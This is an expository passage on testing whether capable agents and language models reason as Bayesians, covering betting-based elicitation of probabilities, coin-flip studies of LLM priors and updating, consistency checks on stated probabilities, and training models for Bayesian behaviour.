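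In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes good performance on average rather than competence at every goal, and he includes agents that see only part of their situation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening after one history and a 20% chance after another. An agent whose memory treats the two histories alike wins half of its bets on the event on average, when it could have won 80%. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore remember the difference. Nayebi stresses that this depends on the tests, because an agent need not remember a distinction that no task uses.

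He also shows that bets at even odds reveal too little. Someone who bets on a fault at even odds thinks it more likely than not, but her probability could be 0.51 or 0.99. To narrow it down, one can offer her a series of choices between winning if the machine is faulty and a lottery with a known chance of winning, set at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the probability of a fault is 0.63, an agent that chooses perfectly prefers the fault bet to the first six lotteries and prefers the lottery from 65% on, which gives an estimate of 0.6. With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 1% from the best possible chance of winning, Nayebi's bound on the typical error is 0.15. This method separates the agent's probability from its loss, because its only aim is to win and a win counts the same in every state.

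### Language models and coin flips

A language model learns to predict text, so by the training argument its prior should reflect how often things appear in text. For coin flips, that means how people write about them, which may differ from how coins fall. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models the results of flips of a biased coin and compared their predictions with Bayesian updating. They report that:

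- the models often start with biased priors, before they see any flips;
- the flips influence the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias does;
- the models broadly update as Bayes' theorem requires, and most of the departures come from poor priors rather than faulty updating;
- how much attention a model's internal mechanism gives to the flips has almost no effect.

The biased starting points are what one would expect if the models absorbed them from text, but confirming this would require counting the flips in the training data. The second finding is not necessarily a fault, since a Bayesian who doubts the statement should let enough flips override it.

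A researcher can safely attribute the departures to a model's prior only if other evidence determines that prior. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 before any flips. That fixes the mean of its prior but not the prior's strength. After five heads in ten flips, a Beta(7, 3) prior gives 0.60 and a Beta(0.7, 0.3) prior gives 0.52, so a researcher who picks the strength afterwards can fit either answer. The fit becomes informative if she estimates the strength from a few sequences and then predicts the model's answers to others. The transfer tests in neuroscience use the same idea.

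If a model assumes the flips come from one coin with a fixed bias, some answers fit no prior. Under that assumption, seeing heads can't make heads less likely on the next flip. The prediction before the first flip must also equal the average of the predictions after heads and after tails, weighted by the probability the model first gave each outcome. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 at first and 0.8 after seeing heads must therefore give it about 0.47 after seeing tails. Researchers can use these checks to test whether the answers come from a single set of probabilities without knowing which one. Neither constraint need hold if the model assumes the coin's bias can change, so researchers have to make clear that it is fixed.

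*BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models' beliefs develop over a conversation, suggests another check of this kind. Some versions give the model one coin flip per message, and others put several flips into one message. The final message gives the totals of heads and tails and asks the model to predict the next flip. A Bayesian who learns nothing from how the flips are grouped should make the same prediction either way, whatever the prior.

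A stricter test is whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. One could ask a model for its probability of a fault and then offer it Nayebi's lotteries. The stated probability predicts where the model should switch, so the test is informative without any fitting. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of this question with the subtitle "Large language model confidences don't align with their actions". With such a mismatch, we could not predict what a model will do by asking what it believes, though the mismatch would not make its choices inadmissible, since they might fit some other prior.

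Engineers can also train for Bayesian behaviour directly. Linlu Qiu and colleagues claim success in the title of their 2026 *Nature Communications* article, *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*. If a program with a known prior generates the lessons, the model's answers on new tasks are an informative test, because the prior determines in advance what those answers should be. Passing would show that Bayesian reasoning can be taught, but not that capable systems develop it unaided.
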